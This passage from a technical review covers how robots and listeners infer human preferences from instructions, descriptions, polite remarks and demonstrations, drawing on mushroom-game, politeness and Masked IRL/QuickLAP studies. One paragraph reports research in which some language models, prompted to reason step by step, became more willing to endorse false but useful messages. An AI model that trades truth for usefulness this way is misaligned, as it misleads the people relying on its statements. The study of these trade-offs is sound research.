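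### Where the gain came from

An appendix compares the literal listener with the one that infers H separately for each kind of message.

| Kind of message | Number | Average change in future reward from pragmatic reading |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1,203 | +0.42 |
| Description | 1,569 | −0.07 |

The overall gain of 0.15 comes entirely from instructions. On most messages, the pragmatic listener did slightly worse than one that interpreted them literally, and the difference is statistically significant.

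Instructions leave a literal listener a lot of room for improvement. In the full game, it earns on average only a quarter of the named mushroom's value per patch, so even "take the spotted green one" earns it 0.75. A pragmatic listener infers from the same words that green and spots are probably good, which helps in patches without a spotted green mushroom.

The literal listener also follows instructions too rigidly in the 25-pick test. It takes the named mushroom whenever it appears, even after its own picks have shown that another is better, and 57% of the instructions named something other than the best mushroom in the game. Following instructions this way helps it early on but limits it later. The researchers note that a more flexible way of following instructions could avoid the later problem, so some of the regret gap is due to the baseline's rigidity.

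Descriptions leave much less to infer than instructions do. "Green is +2" already states a weight, so pragmatic inference can add only guesses about the features the guide didn't mention, and it makes the listener less sure of the one she did. In the model, the guide cares only about what the tourist picks, and "spotted is +1" leads to nearly the same picks as "spotted is +2". A listener told that spots are worth 1 therefore still gives substantial probability to 2. In the smaller game, the listener's estimate for green was only 1.16 after it heard "green is +2".

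Participants, however, almost always gave the true value, so a listener that believed their descriptions was nearly always right. Sumers and colleagues propose adding truthfulness to the speaker's aims. They didn't test that, but a rough calculation suggests it could help. A listener that believed descriptions and interpreted only instructions pragmatically would have scored about 0.97, more than any listener in the table.

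The checks may have made the sample a little more truthful than usual. On eight extra trials, participants had to describe a given feature, and the researchers dropped anyone who picked the wrong value more than once. The true value also led to a good mushroom on these trials, so the checks don't show what people do when a falsehood is more useful than the truth.

### The risk of assuming a teacher

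A pragmatic listener relies on the speaker choosing her words or actions for his benefit. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) argued that robots should interpret people's actions this way, because a person who knows that a robot is learning from her will act in ways that teach it.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens if the robot is wrong about this. In their example, a robot knows it may use the pavement and has to work out whether it may also walk on the grass. It watches a person who can reach her goal equally well by either route. If she doesn't mind the grass, she will take each route half the time when she is just walking, but she will take the grass when she is trying to teach the robot, because that is the only way to show it is allowed.

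Suppose she takes the pavement. A robot that assumes she is just walking, and had no opinion beforehand, puts the chance that grass is allowed at 1/3. A robot that assumes she is teaching concludes with certainty that grass is forbidden. If she was just walking, that conclusion is wrong one time in three.

The robot can also make the opposite error, by treating a teacher as someone who is just walking. It then learns less than it could, but isn't certain of anything false. Milli and Dragan call the robot that assumes no teaching literal and the one that assumes teaching pedagogic, and they prove that the literal robot's error is never the worse one. Their proof covers any game in which the person and the robot share the same payoff, and has three steps:

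1. A teaching person with a pedagogic robot does at least as well as a teaching person with a literal robot, because the pedagogic robot's behaviour is the best response to teaching.
2. A teaching person with a literal robot does at least as well as a literal person with a literal robot, because teaching means improving on ordinary behaviour with that robot in mind.
3. A literal person with a literal robot does at least as well as a literal person with a pedagogic robot, because the literal robot's behaviour is the best response to a literal person.

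Treating a teacher as a non-teacher comes second in this chain, and treating a non-teacher as a teacher comes last.

They then tested the ranking on data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people moved around a grid with a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, which makes eight possible reward functions. In half of the conditions, participants earned points only for their own moves. In the other half, they were also teaching, and knew that another person would learn from watching them and that they would share in the learner's score. The robots had to infer which colours were safe.

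As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't significant. The pedagogic robot used a leading model of teaching from cognitive science, with parameters that earlier researchers had fitted to the same kind of data.

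One reason is that not everyone who is asked to teach does so. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot still outperformed the literal one in the simulation, so the mix explains only part of the result. They attribute the rest to other differences between people and the model, which nobody has identified.

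Milli and Dragan also gave the pedagogic robot a more realistic model, in which people are partly teaching and partly not. This predicted people's movements much better but didn't improve the robot's inferences. A model can predict behaviour better and still infer goals worse. They give an example with two possible goals and nine observed actions. One model makes the nine actions four times as probable as the other does, but it gives the nine true goals a combined probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the other. The better predictor fits the common actions well, but it gives one ambiguous action the same probability under both goals, so that action provides no information about the goal.

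### How far inferring the horizon answers this

Sumers and colleagues cite Milli and Dragan's work as the reason for inferring H. In the mushroom game, pragmatic listeners beat the literal one even when they assumed the wrong horizon, but this is not a clear answer to Milli and Dragan because the two papers use different baselines. Milli and Dragan's literal robot infers a reward function from what it sees. The literal listener in the mushroom game infers from an instruction only what to pick when that mushroom is there, which makes it easier to beat. The pragmatic listener who assumes H = 1 is a closer match, because it infers rewards but takes the guide to be thinking only of the present patch. Inferring the horizon gains 0.11 over that listener, not 0.15.

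Assuming H = 4 also did better than assuming H = 1, by 0.91 to 0.83, although a long horizon is the riskier assumption. This doesn't contradict the proof, which compares people who teach with people who don't. Guides with short and long horizons are both trying to help and differ only in how far ahead they look. A long horizon was also right more often, because two thirds of the itineraries had more than one patch.

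The result on descriptions is more worrying. Participants were trying to be helpful and the pragmatic listener modeled speakers as helpful, yet a literal listener did better. Milli and Dragan found the same thing with demonstrations. Inferring the horizon couldn't prevent this, because no value of H would have corrected the model's mistake about truthfulness.

The experiment also ruled out several mistakes that a real listener might make. Participants learned beforehand that tourists who can't find the named mushroom pick at random, so they were advising the same literal-minded listener that the model assumes. They chose from the same 25 messages that the model considers, and both sides agreed on what every word meant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes later work on learners that are wrong about the options a person was choosing from, where the damage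 ranged from none to severe depending on the type of error. An owner talking freely to her robot has no fixed list of messages, so her robot could easily make errors of this kind.

Inferring the horizon probably works better than inferring whether someone is teaching because words reveal more than actions about what a person has in mind. A person walking on the pavement looks much the same whether or not she is teaching, but a guide who says "green is +2" beside a patch with no green mushrooms is almost certainly thinking about other patches.

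Later research by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, is somewhat more encouraging about imperfect models in general. They proved that a tiny error in the model of a person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward, but their proof needs errors at exactly the actions the learner observes. They also proved a limit on the error in the inferred reward under an extra condition, which roughly says that as a reward keeps rising, an action that has started to become less likely doesn't become more likely again. The expected squared error in the reward weights is then at most 2/c times the average gap between the model and the person's actual behaviour, where c measures how strongly the condition holds. A better model lowers this limit, but it can still do worse in a particular case, as Milli and Dragan's example shows.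 Hong and colleagues tested the idea on demonstrations in simulated grids and a moon-landing game, not on language.

Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, tested mismatched pairs in a simulated game where the listener picks the right picture from a description of its colour, its shape or both. A pragmatic listener paired with a more literal speaker than it expected scored 85.6%, and a literal listener scored 85.5%. The mismatch didn't hurt the pragmatic listener's score, probably because the more literal speaker used longer descriptions, which left less to infer. But even this speaker chose words with a listener in mind, so the test doesn't cover someone who isn't trying to inform anyone.

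Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue that pragmatic robots have an advantage even when their model of the person is inaccurate, because they respond more to what she does. In their example, a person and a robot each add one block to a stack of two. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, but the robot begins with only a 25% belief in A. If she puts her block at the side, a literal robot raises that belief only to 40%, because someone who wanted B would do the same half the time. It then puts its own block on top and completes B. If she puts her block on top instead, A is no longer possible, so she cannot get A from the literal robot with either move.

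A pragmatic robot reasons that a person who wanted B would have put her block on top, since a literal robot could not have misunderstood that. It concludes that she wants A and finishes it, whatever it believed at the start. Lazarski and Fisac prove this for people who choose perfectly, and they test it in a simulation of the same block game. The older risk remains for less careful people, since someone who wants B and happens to start at the side would get A from the pragmatic robot. But once she knows how that robot reacts, she can get either shape, which she can't do with the literal robot.

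The horizon problem arises in a practical form in recent robotics papers. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), a person's written correction rescues a robot that is failing at a task, but the robot learns nothing from it, so each new task or change of workspace needs a new sentence. In effect, every correction has a horizon of 1. The paper calls it an open problem whether a robot can keep what a correction expresses and apply it elsewhere.

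*CRAFT* (2026) calls the range of situations a correction should cover its reach. A household robot that interprets a correction too narrowly repeats the mistake in the next room, and one that interprets it too broadly stops doing things that were fine. CRAFT has no model of why the person spoke. When the robot has already received feedback in a nearly identical situation, it relies on memory. Otherwise it combines several predictions, giving more weight to those that have matched people's past yes-or-no verdicts. It therefore needs some verdicts before it can judge the reach well, while a listener who infers the speaker's horizon has an estimate after one sentence, provided its model of the speaker is roughly right.

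## What speakers aim at: truth, usefulness and politeness

In the mushroom game, the pragmatic listener did worse than the literal one on descriptions. This was because Sumers and colleagues had modelled a guide who would give a false number if it helped the tourist, but participants nearly always gave the true one. A pragmatic listener needs an accurate model of why people say what they do. Besides helping, people want to tell the truth and to spare each other's feelings, and these aims can require different words.

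### A useful exaggeration

One patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1 point), a solid red one (0) and a striped blue one (−3). Spots add 1 point. A tourist who hears "Spotted is +1" picks the spotted mushroom 91% of the time and earns 0.77 points on average, because he occasionally picks the blue one. If the guide says "Spotted is +2", the tourist has a false belief about spots but earns 0.99 on average, because he picks the spotted mushroom more than 99% of the time.

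The exaggeration works because the tourist chooses more consistently when one option looks much better than the others. If this is the only advice he gets, it also helps him in later patches, where his average rises from 0.56 to 0.64. It causes trouble when he combines it with something else he knows. Suppose he has also learned that blue is worth −2 and has to choose between a spotted blue mushroom (worth −1) and a solid red one (worth 0). With the true value for spots, he picks the red one 95% of the time. With the false value, he thinks both are worth 0 and picks each half the time.

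Other falsehoods help only in the patch where the guide tells them. In this patch, "Red is +2" has the same effect as the true message "Blue is −2", since the tourist only needs to know which colour is better. Over all patches, he averages 0.96 points with the true message and 0 with the false one.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, simulated three speakers with different aims in a game with the same point scheme, using coloured shapes instead of mushrooms. One speaker only wants the listener to have true beliefs. Another picks out the best object on display and tries to get the listener to choose it. The third tries to maximise the listener's average points.

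| Speaker's aim | True messages | Points in the visible set | Points over all sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give true beliefs | 100% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Get the best object chosen | 33% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Maximise the listener's points | 36% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The truthful speaker does badly in the visible set because she doesn't consider which facts are relevant. To a listener who knows nothing, "red is 0" is as informative as "green is +2", so she picks a true message at random. With the other two speakers, the listener earns more than twice as much in the visible set, mostly because they say false things, but slightly less elsewhere.

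When the speakers considered all nine objects at once, the one who maximises points told the truth 53% of the time, and her messages earned 0.95 over all sets. A perfectly consistent version of her always said "green is +2", which is true. Her truthfulness depended partly on the available messages, since 2 was the largest number she could say. If she could have said "green is +3", she would have had a reason to.

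### How much people care about the truth

These were simulations, so they left open what people do. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, ran two experiments on it and modelled the speaker with a weighted sum:

U(u) = λ · (points the listener earns after hearing u) + (1 − λ) · T(u)

T(u) is 1 if the message is true and −1 if it is false. A speaker with λ = 0 cares only about truth, and one with λ = 1 cares only about the listener's points.

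*How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which participants played a guide who can see the mushrooms in a tourist's patch. In the first experiment they chose from 30 messages, one for each of the six features at each value from −2 to +2. In the second they saw a single message and moved a slider between saying it and staying silent. Many of these messages put truth and usefulness in conflict. "Red is +1" is false, but it can steer a tourist away from a blue mushroom. "Spots are +1" is true, but it does harm when the spotted mushroom is blue. For example, if the patch has a spotted blue mushroom, a solid red one and a solid green one, a tourist who hears nothing averages 0.33 points, and one who hears "Spots are +1" averages −0.82.

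Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, which formalizes the 2023 model in code, lists the values of λ that best fit the participants. Some participants had instructions that favoured truth or usefulness.

| Instructions | λ when choosing from 30 messages | λ when speaking or staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards truth | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Neutral | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Pushed towards usefulness | 0.85 | 0.90 |

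People given neutral instructions cared about both truth and usefulness, and they found a false message more acceptable the more it helped. The neutral λ is higher in the second experiment, probably because a guide with 30 messages can usually find one that is both true and useful, while a guide with one message can only accept or reject it.

In the spotted mushroom example, the exaggeration earns the tourist 0.21 more points but loses 2 on the truth scale. A guide therefore prefers it only if her λ is above 0.90, which is close to the λ of participants who were thinking mainly of usefulness.

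Suppose the tourist hears "Spotted is +2" and wants to know whether to believe it. He thinks spots are equally likely to be worth 1 or 2, and the guide is choosing between those two numbers (β = 3, with everything else as in the game). If her λ is 0.55, he should be 92% sure that spots are worth 2. At 0.85 he should be 67% sure. At 1, the value for the guide in the earlier mushroom model, he should be only 52% sure, so he learns almost nothing from the number she gave.

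The tourist also has to know which decision the guide had in mind. Liu and colleagues mention studies in which people asked for the time rounded it to the nearest five minutes, but gave the exact time to someone setting a watch. A rounded answer like "half past three" is accurate enough for someone going to a meeting, but it would leave the watch a few minutes off.

Asking a language model what it would say gives a ready-made speaker model, but one that may not trade off truth and usefulness as people do. Liu and colleagues tested several models from 2023 and 2024 on the same tasks. In the second task, with neutral instructions, GPT-4 Turbo did not endorse false messages however much they helped, whereas people grew more willing to as the benefit rose. A learner that used it as a stand-in for a human guide would have trusted people's numbers too much. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning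 moved some smaller models toward usefulness over truth, raising Mixtral Instruct's λ from 0.50 to 0.85 in the first task. These models are old now, but the test would still be worth running on any model used as a speaker model.

### A poem that wasn't terrible

A guide who exaggerates about spots does it for the tourist's benefit, but people who comment on someone's work often avoid the plain truth because it would hurt. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) studies a case in which Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how it was. Ann has a private rating of the poem, from zero to three hearts. She can say "It was" or "It wasn't", followed by "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing".

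Their model starts with a speaker who has two aims:

U(u | s) = φ · ln L₀(s | u) + (1 − φ) · (average hearts that u suggests) − C(u)

Here s is the number of hearts the poem deserves, and L₀ is the literal listener. The first term rewards Ann for conveying her real opinion and the second for making Bob feel good, with φ setting the balance between them. C is the penalty for longer phrases.

A simplified version with made-up meanings shows how this affects "It wasn't terrible". Suppose that remark is true of poems with one, two or three hearts, "terrible" only of those with zero, "bad" of zero or one, "good" of two or three, and "amazing" only of three. Ann picks one of these five remarks, and none is penalized for the effort of saying it. The table gives the chance that she says "It wasn't terrible".

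| Hearts deserved | Ann only informs | Ann informs and pleases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

A literal listener who hears the remark expects 2 hearts. A listener who assumes that Ann only wants to inform expects 1.8, and one who assumes that she also wants to please expects 1.4. The last estimate is the lowest because a speaker who wants to please would have enjoyed praising a good poem.

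Bob doesn't know how kind Ann is being, so the listener in the paper infers φ and the poem's heart rating together. "It was terrible" is easy to interpret, since someone who wanted to please would hardly say it. "It was amazing" is ambiguous, because the poem may be excellent or Ann may just be nice. "It wasn't bad" could be an honest description of a two-heart poem or a kind description of a worse one.

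Many models of politeness include only these two aims, as *The alignment model of indirect communication* notes. Yoon and colleagues add a third, the speaker's wish to give a certain impression of herself. Ann's total utility has separate weights on informing Bob, pleasing him and making him think that she is honest, kind or some mix of the two. If she wants to look kind, she gushes. If she wants to look honest, she says "It was terrible", which a person trying to please would never say. If she wants to look both, the best choices are remarks like "It wasn't terrible", which avoid the insult without claiming much.

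To test this, they asked 202 people on Mechanical Turk what Ann would say. Each person answered for all four heart ratings under three goals: to be informative, to make Bob feel good, or both. The instructions never mentioned the impression Ann makes. When Ann had both goals, participants chose more negated phrases as the poems got worse, and this trend was stronger than under either goal alone. For a poem that deserved zero hearts, they favoured "It wasn't terrible" and "It wasn't bad", which are literally false or close to it.

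Only the model with all three aims predicted that preference. In a comparison that penalises extra flexibility, it explained the data at least 50,000 times better than the next best model, which left out the wish to please. It beat the usual model, which has only the aims of informing and pleasing, by a factor in the tens of billions. The fitted weights were as follows.

| Ann's stated goal | Inform | Please | Make an impression |
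|---|---|---|---|
| Be informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Make Bob feel good | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

The desire to make an impression got the largest weight under every goal, even when participants were told only to give accurate feedback. So harsh criticism may also be partly a performance. Yoon and colleagues note that someone who wants to seem informative should speak more negatively than someone who is simply being informative.

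A listener who hears "It wasn't terrible" should therefore infer that the poem was probably poor and that the speaker is trying to be kind. The listener in the paper infers some of this, since it takes the remark as a sign of kindness and leans towards one heart. But it assumes a speaker with only two aims, and it reasons one level less deeply than the people in the experiment. Yoon and colleagues doubt that listeners often reason further than this, but a program could if it had a good enough estimate of the weights.

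A sentiment score goes wrong in the opposite direction. VADER, the word-list program in the chat-game learners, gives "terrible" a strongly negative score, and after a negation it reverses the sign and shrinks the result by about a quarter. On the chat game's scale, "It wasn't terrible" scores about 11 and "It was good" scores 13. Suppose a teacher said "It wasn't terrible" after the round in which the learner picked up one light-blue square and one yellow circle. The literal learner would estimate that each was worth about 10.7 points, when no object in the game is worth more than 10. The rules for neutral or unmentioned things wouldn't help, because the program scores the sentence as clear praise.

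The experiment is limited evidence about how people give feedback to machines. Participants chose from eight phrases what an imaginary woman would say to an imaginary poet. People may care less about a robot's feelings than about the poet's, though they might still want to seem reasonable, especially if someone else is listening. Yoon and colleagues also expect the weights to vary between cultures.

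### "Alex sang a song"

Ann used a word that evaluates the poem, but people can also criticise without one. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) gives the example of Betsy, who has been to a talent show where your mutual friend Alex performed. You ask her how Alex's performance was, and she says, "Alex sang a song."

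Suppose you ask Betsy how Alex's performance was, and she answers with a fact you could have guessed. She could have said "Alex was great" just as easily, so she probably didn't think so. The paper's intended reading is that the performance was dull. If she answers "Danny's performance was excellent", she probably doesn't want to talk about Alex's. If she says, at great length, that Alex made noises that more or less followed the music of an opera aria, the performance was probably poor.

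Every word in "Alex sang a song" is neutral, so its sentiment score is about zero. The literal learner in the chat game would treat that score as a confident measurement that the performance was neither good nor bad. The pragmatic learner would do worse, because it treats neutral remarks as praise. That rule made sense for a teacher who typed "pink circles", which in effect answered the question of what to collect, but Betsy was answering the question of how good the performance was. What a neutral remark implies depends on the question it answers, and neither learner has a record of that question.

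Lin and colleagues took their list of things a speaker could have said from other customers' sentences, which would be no use for a talent show. Tsvilodub and colleagues have language models produce the alternatives. Their program for remarks like Betsy's works in four steps:

1. A language model checks the remark against nine assumptions based on Grice's maxims, such as "the answer is as informative as is required by the context". A separate check asks whether the wording is oddly elaborate.
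2. The program picks the most plausible of the violated assumptions.
3. A language model suggests four things the speaker could have meant, given that violation.
4. The program matches the suggestions to the four options in a multiple-choice question and takes the most common match.

The researchers wrote 24 short stories like Betsy's, each with five versions of the reply, and asked 285 people to pick the intended meaning. People chose the implied meaning more often than the literal one, but in the fitted estimates the literal choice was still a little over half as likely as the implied one. A learner that always looked for hidden criticism would therefore interpret the speaker differently from many people.

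On these stories and an older set, the four-step program roughly doubled the odds of choosing the intended meaning, compared with having the same language models answer directly. The gain came from the weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama model. GPT-4o did about as well without the steps.

Grice's maxims explain only part of the gain. The program still beat direct answering by almost as much when the researchers removed the assumptions and kept only the suggestions, and even when they replaced the maxims with absurd assumptions, such as that Betsy's answer "is relevant to building a house". The real maxims did best, by a small but reliable margin.

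Tests of the separate steps gave similar results. The researchers asked 91 people whether replies violated the assumptions, and the most common answer was no. GPT-3.5 Turbo found violations almost everywhere, including in "Alex performed really well", a plain answer to the question. A learner that relied on such a check would treat almost every reply as a hint. The suggested meanings were much better. In another survey, 108 people rated them about as natural as meanings the researchers had written by hand. However, 83% of those people failed an attention check, and in most cases the participants didn't clearly prefer the hand-written implied meaning to the literal one. The researchers report the same pattern among those who passed.

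The language models also did well at suggesting other ways to put something. For example, the reply "Alex caused the audience to laugh" suggests that Alex did it by accident, because otherwise Betsy would have said that Alex "made the audience laugh". To infer this, a program needs to come up with the ordinary phrase. People rated the language model's phrases as no less natural than the researchers' own, which goes some way towards answering Goodman and Frank's question about where the alternatives come from. Judging the alternatives is still the weak point, at least for the older models in the study. A learner needs that step to turn a list of possible meanings into an estimate of what the person wants.

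### The price of more motives

Speakers aim at truth, usefulness and politeness, so a learner that ignores these motives will misread people. But each motive added to the speaker model is another possible explanation for the same words, so the words give less information about the reward.

The five remarks about the poem show how quickly this happens. Suppose some people want only to please, so they ignore the poem itself and make nicer remarks more often. Everyone else wants only to inform. Bob hears "It was amazing".

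| Share of people who only want to please | Chance that the poem deserves 3 hearts | Expected hearts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 79% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 42% | 1.8 |

Before Ann spoke, Bob expected the poem to deserve 1.5 hearts. If half of all people are just being nice, the highest praise raises that estimate by only 0.3. Criticism is much more informative. With the same mix of people, "It was terrible" leaves him 91% sure that the poem deserves no hearts, since people who want to please almost never say it. A learner that allows for politeness should therefore give more weight to a complaint than to a compliment of the same strength, unless the speaker criticises in order to look honest.

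The researchers could estimate people's motives because they knew the truth. Yoon and colleagues told participants how many hearts the poem deserved, and Sumers and colleagues set the value of every mushroom. A household robot doesn't know the truth, so it has to learn both how much its owner likes what it did and how polite she is from the same few remarks. This is hard because an easily pleased owner and a polite one sound the same. A model that fits people's words better also may not infer what they want better, as Milli and Dragan found with demonstrations.

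More remarks from the same person help if they vary. If she says "great" about everything, the robot learns little from each "great", but it would learn something from a single "fine". The robot could also use evidence that doesn't depend on her manners, such as whether she moves the robot to another outlet after praising the one it chose.

The learner could ask the speaker to be frank. In the mushroom experiments, a sentence or two of instructions stressing truth had a large effect, lowering λ from 0.55 to 0.35 when participants chose among many messages and from 0.75 to 0.15 when they could speak or stay silent. Asking for frankness may work less well for opinions than for facts about a mushroom's spots, because when Yoon and colleagues' participants had to give Bob accurate feedback, the wish to please nearly vanished from their answers but the wish to make an impression grew.

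## Robots that combine words with demonstrations or observed actions

A person's actions are also evidence of what she wants, and politeness probably distorts them less than it distorts praise. But actions can be ambiguous too. Some recent robots use a person's words to infer the purpose of her actions, while others use her actions to interpret an ambiguous request.

### What a demonstration leaves open

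Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that a person demonstrating a task is more likely to take a path the more reward it earns her:

P(path | w) ∝ exp(w·φ(path))

Here φ(path) is the sum of the features along the path. The learner looks for the weights w that make the demonstrated paths most probable. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this problem ill-posed, because several reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour.

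Suppose a robot arm has to carry coffee across a table. The direct path passes over a laptop, and a detour avoids the laptop but passes close to the owner. The owner guides the arm along the detour. She would choose the detour with probability 0.88 if she dislikes coffee near the laptop (a weight of −2), and with the same probability if she doesn't care about the laptop but likes the cup to pass near her (a weight of +2). More demonstrations on the same table therefore wouldn't show which explanation is right.

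Demonstrations in more than one environment can help resolve ambiguity about the reward. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), earlier work showed that as few as two environments are enough if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. But demonstrations take a person's time, and a household robot usually can't rearrange the home to create another environment.

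The person may also fail to demonstrate something she cares about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, imagine someone who concentrates on keeping the cup level and lets it pass the laptop at various distances. They give each feature its own attention level, β, so that the probability of a path depends on the product of β and the feature's weight. A person who doesn't care about the laptop has a weight of 0, and one who cares but wasn't attending to it has a β of 0, so their paths look the same.

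Their robot looks for features that vary a lot across demonstrations, since people tend to keep the features they attend to consistent. It then tells the person, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks her to demonstrate again with that in mind. In a simulation and a study with a real robot arm, the robot recovered the reward better with these targeted requests than with random ones.

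### Turning an instruction into a mask

The owner could also have said "Stay away from my laptop" while she guided the arm. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses such sentences to tell the learner which features matter.

Their robot describes each moment with 19 numbers: three for the position of its hand, nine for the hand's rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. A neural network computes a reward from these numbers and the instruction. Fu and colleagues had already trained a reward network on commands and demonstrations in this way. But with few demonstrations, such a network can learn coincidental patterns. If the owner happened to stand on the left whenever she demonstrated, the reward may depend on where she stands.

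To prevent this, Hwang and colleagues ask a language model, GPT-4o, which of the 19 numbers matter for the instruction. The model receives a description of the scene and returns a mask, a list with a 1 for each relevant number and a 0 for the rest. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask keeps the positions of the hand and the laptop.

The simplest way to use the mask would be to set the irrelevant numbers to zero before they reach the network. Hwang and colleagues call this explicit masking. If the language model wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, the network can no longer tell where the laptop is. Masked IRL instead adds a penalty to the training objective:

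J = L_IRL + λ · L_mask

L_IRL is the usual loss, which is lower when the reward makes the demonstrations more probable. To compute L_mask, the software takes each state in a demonstration, adds random noise between 0 and 1 to one irrelevant number at a time, and totals how much the reward changes. λ, the weight on this penalty, was 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

For example, suppose the reward rises by 0.5 for each unit the owner moves to the left, and the mask marks her position as irrelevant. The noise averages 0.5, so it changes the reward by 0.25 on average, and with λ at 10 the penalty is 2.5 for each state. The network will drop this dependence unless it helps a lot in explaining the demonstrations. So if the mask wrongly marks a useful feature as irrelevant, the network is penalized for using that feature but can still use it.

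### Filling in a vague instruction

People often leave out part of what they mean. If the owner says only "Stay away", the robot doesn't know whether to avoid the laptop, the table or her.

Hwang and colleagues prompt another language model, GPT-5, with the vague instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. They ask it for a clearer instruction that explains why the two paths differ. If the demonstration stays further from the table than the shortest path does, "Stay away" becomes "Stay away from the table". If the demonstration avoids two objects, GPT-5 can return two instructions, and both become training data.

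This resembles pragmatic inference because the method looks for a meaning that would explain both the person's words and her movement. But it does not assign probabilities to what she would say under each preference. Instead, it relies on the language model's judgement, with some guidance from the researchers. In their prompt, they explain, for example, that height matters most for distance from the table, while horizontal distance matters more for a low object like a laptop.

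They tested this with six preferences, to stay close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. Some instructions omitted the object ("Stay close") and others omitted the relation ("Table"). The clarified instructions included the right one 76.4% of the time. A single random guess would be right about 42% of the time, since it would choose among three objects or between two relations.

The table shows how well the masks matched the true ones. Precision is the share of numbers marked relevant that really were, and recall is the share of relevant numbers that the mask marked.

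| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Clarified from the demonstration | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 |

When the instruction was vague, the language model marked too many numbers as relevant. Clarifying the instruction removed many of the extra numbers but also a few relevant ones. The researchers trained the reward network using the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, so the gains they report from clarification are probably somewhat overstated.

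### How many demonstrations the words save

The main experiments used a simulated seven-joint Franka arm that delivers a coffee mug. The simulated people cared about up to five features: the mug's distance from the table, the person, the person's face and the laptop, and whether the mug was upright. Each feature had a weight of −1, 0 or 1, which gives 242 preferences besides complete indifference. The researchers trained each network on 40 preferences, then fine-tuned it on 30 new ones. The score is the share of path pairs in which the learned reward was higher for the path the simulated person would prefer.

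Masked IRL matched or beat a network that received the instruction but no mask. The network without masks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach a comparable score, and explicit masking needed up to 33% more. The paper's abstract gives 4.7 as a maximum, but the results section appears to describe it as an average.

Explicit masking did well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's masks. The gap grew with more demonstrations, presumably because the network couldn't use them to recover information the mask had removed. Masked IRL outperformed the unmasked network with both kinds of mask.

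Two experts guided the real arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The researchers used each learned reward to choose a path for preferences that weren't in the training data, and measured how much true reward the choice lost compared with the best path available. Using the language model's masks, Masked IRL lost 44.8% less than the unmasked network, and using perfect masks it lost 59.4% less. The experts were given the preferences to demonstrate, so this tests the method on human movements but not on the way people talk.

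### Which feature, and in which direction

A mask marks the laptop as relevant but does not indicate whether to approach or avoid it. Masked IRL infers that direction from the demonstrations and from the network's own interpretation of the sentence. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gets it from the language model as well.

In their main example, a person in a partly self-driving car turns the wheel and says "Stay away from the cones!" One call to a language model produces a mask. Another estimates how much each weight should change, with a confidence between 0 and 1. QuickLAP treats the estimate as a noisy measurement of the change she wants, much as the chat-game learners treated sentiment as a noisy measurement of the weights. For each feature, the update is

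new weight = old weight + (σ² · Δφ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

Here μ is the change the language model suggests, Δφ is how much her steering changed the feature, and σ² is the noise in the suggestion, which is high when confidence is low. Λ is how strongly the update keeps the weight near its old value. It is low for features in the mask and high for the rest.

When Λ is 1 and the language model is confident, with σ² at 0.1, the update takes 91% of the suggested change and 9% of the change from steering. If σ² is 9, it takes 10% and 90%. The update therefore relies mostly on the steering when someone says "Stay away!" beside a cone and a puddle, but not when they say "Stay away from the cones!"

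On a simulated road with a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.59 for steering alone, 0.30 for steering with a mask and 0.08 for the full method. On a simulated arm, the mask alone lowered the error only from 0.102 to 0.100, while the full method lowered it to 0.044. So knowing only which features matter can be much less useful than also knowing how they should change.

In simulation, a version that updated only from the language model's suggestions did about as well as the full method, but it did worse with 15 non-expert drivers (p = 0.015). The drivers said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond directly to any of the robot's features. One told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it.

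Abi Nader and colleagues considered it "not feasible" to model how people choose free-form sentences given what they want, so they use the language model's estimate instead. An earlier system had modeled this choice for a narrower kind of sentence.

### Which plan would lead to these words

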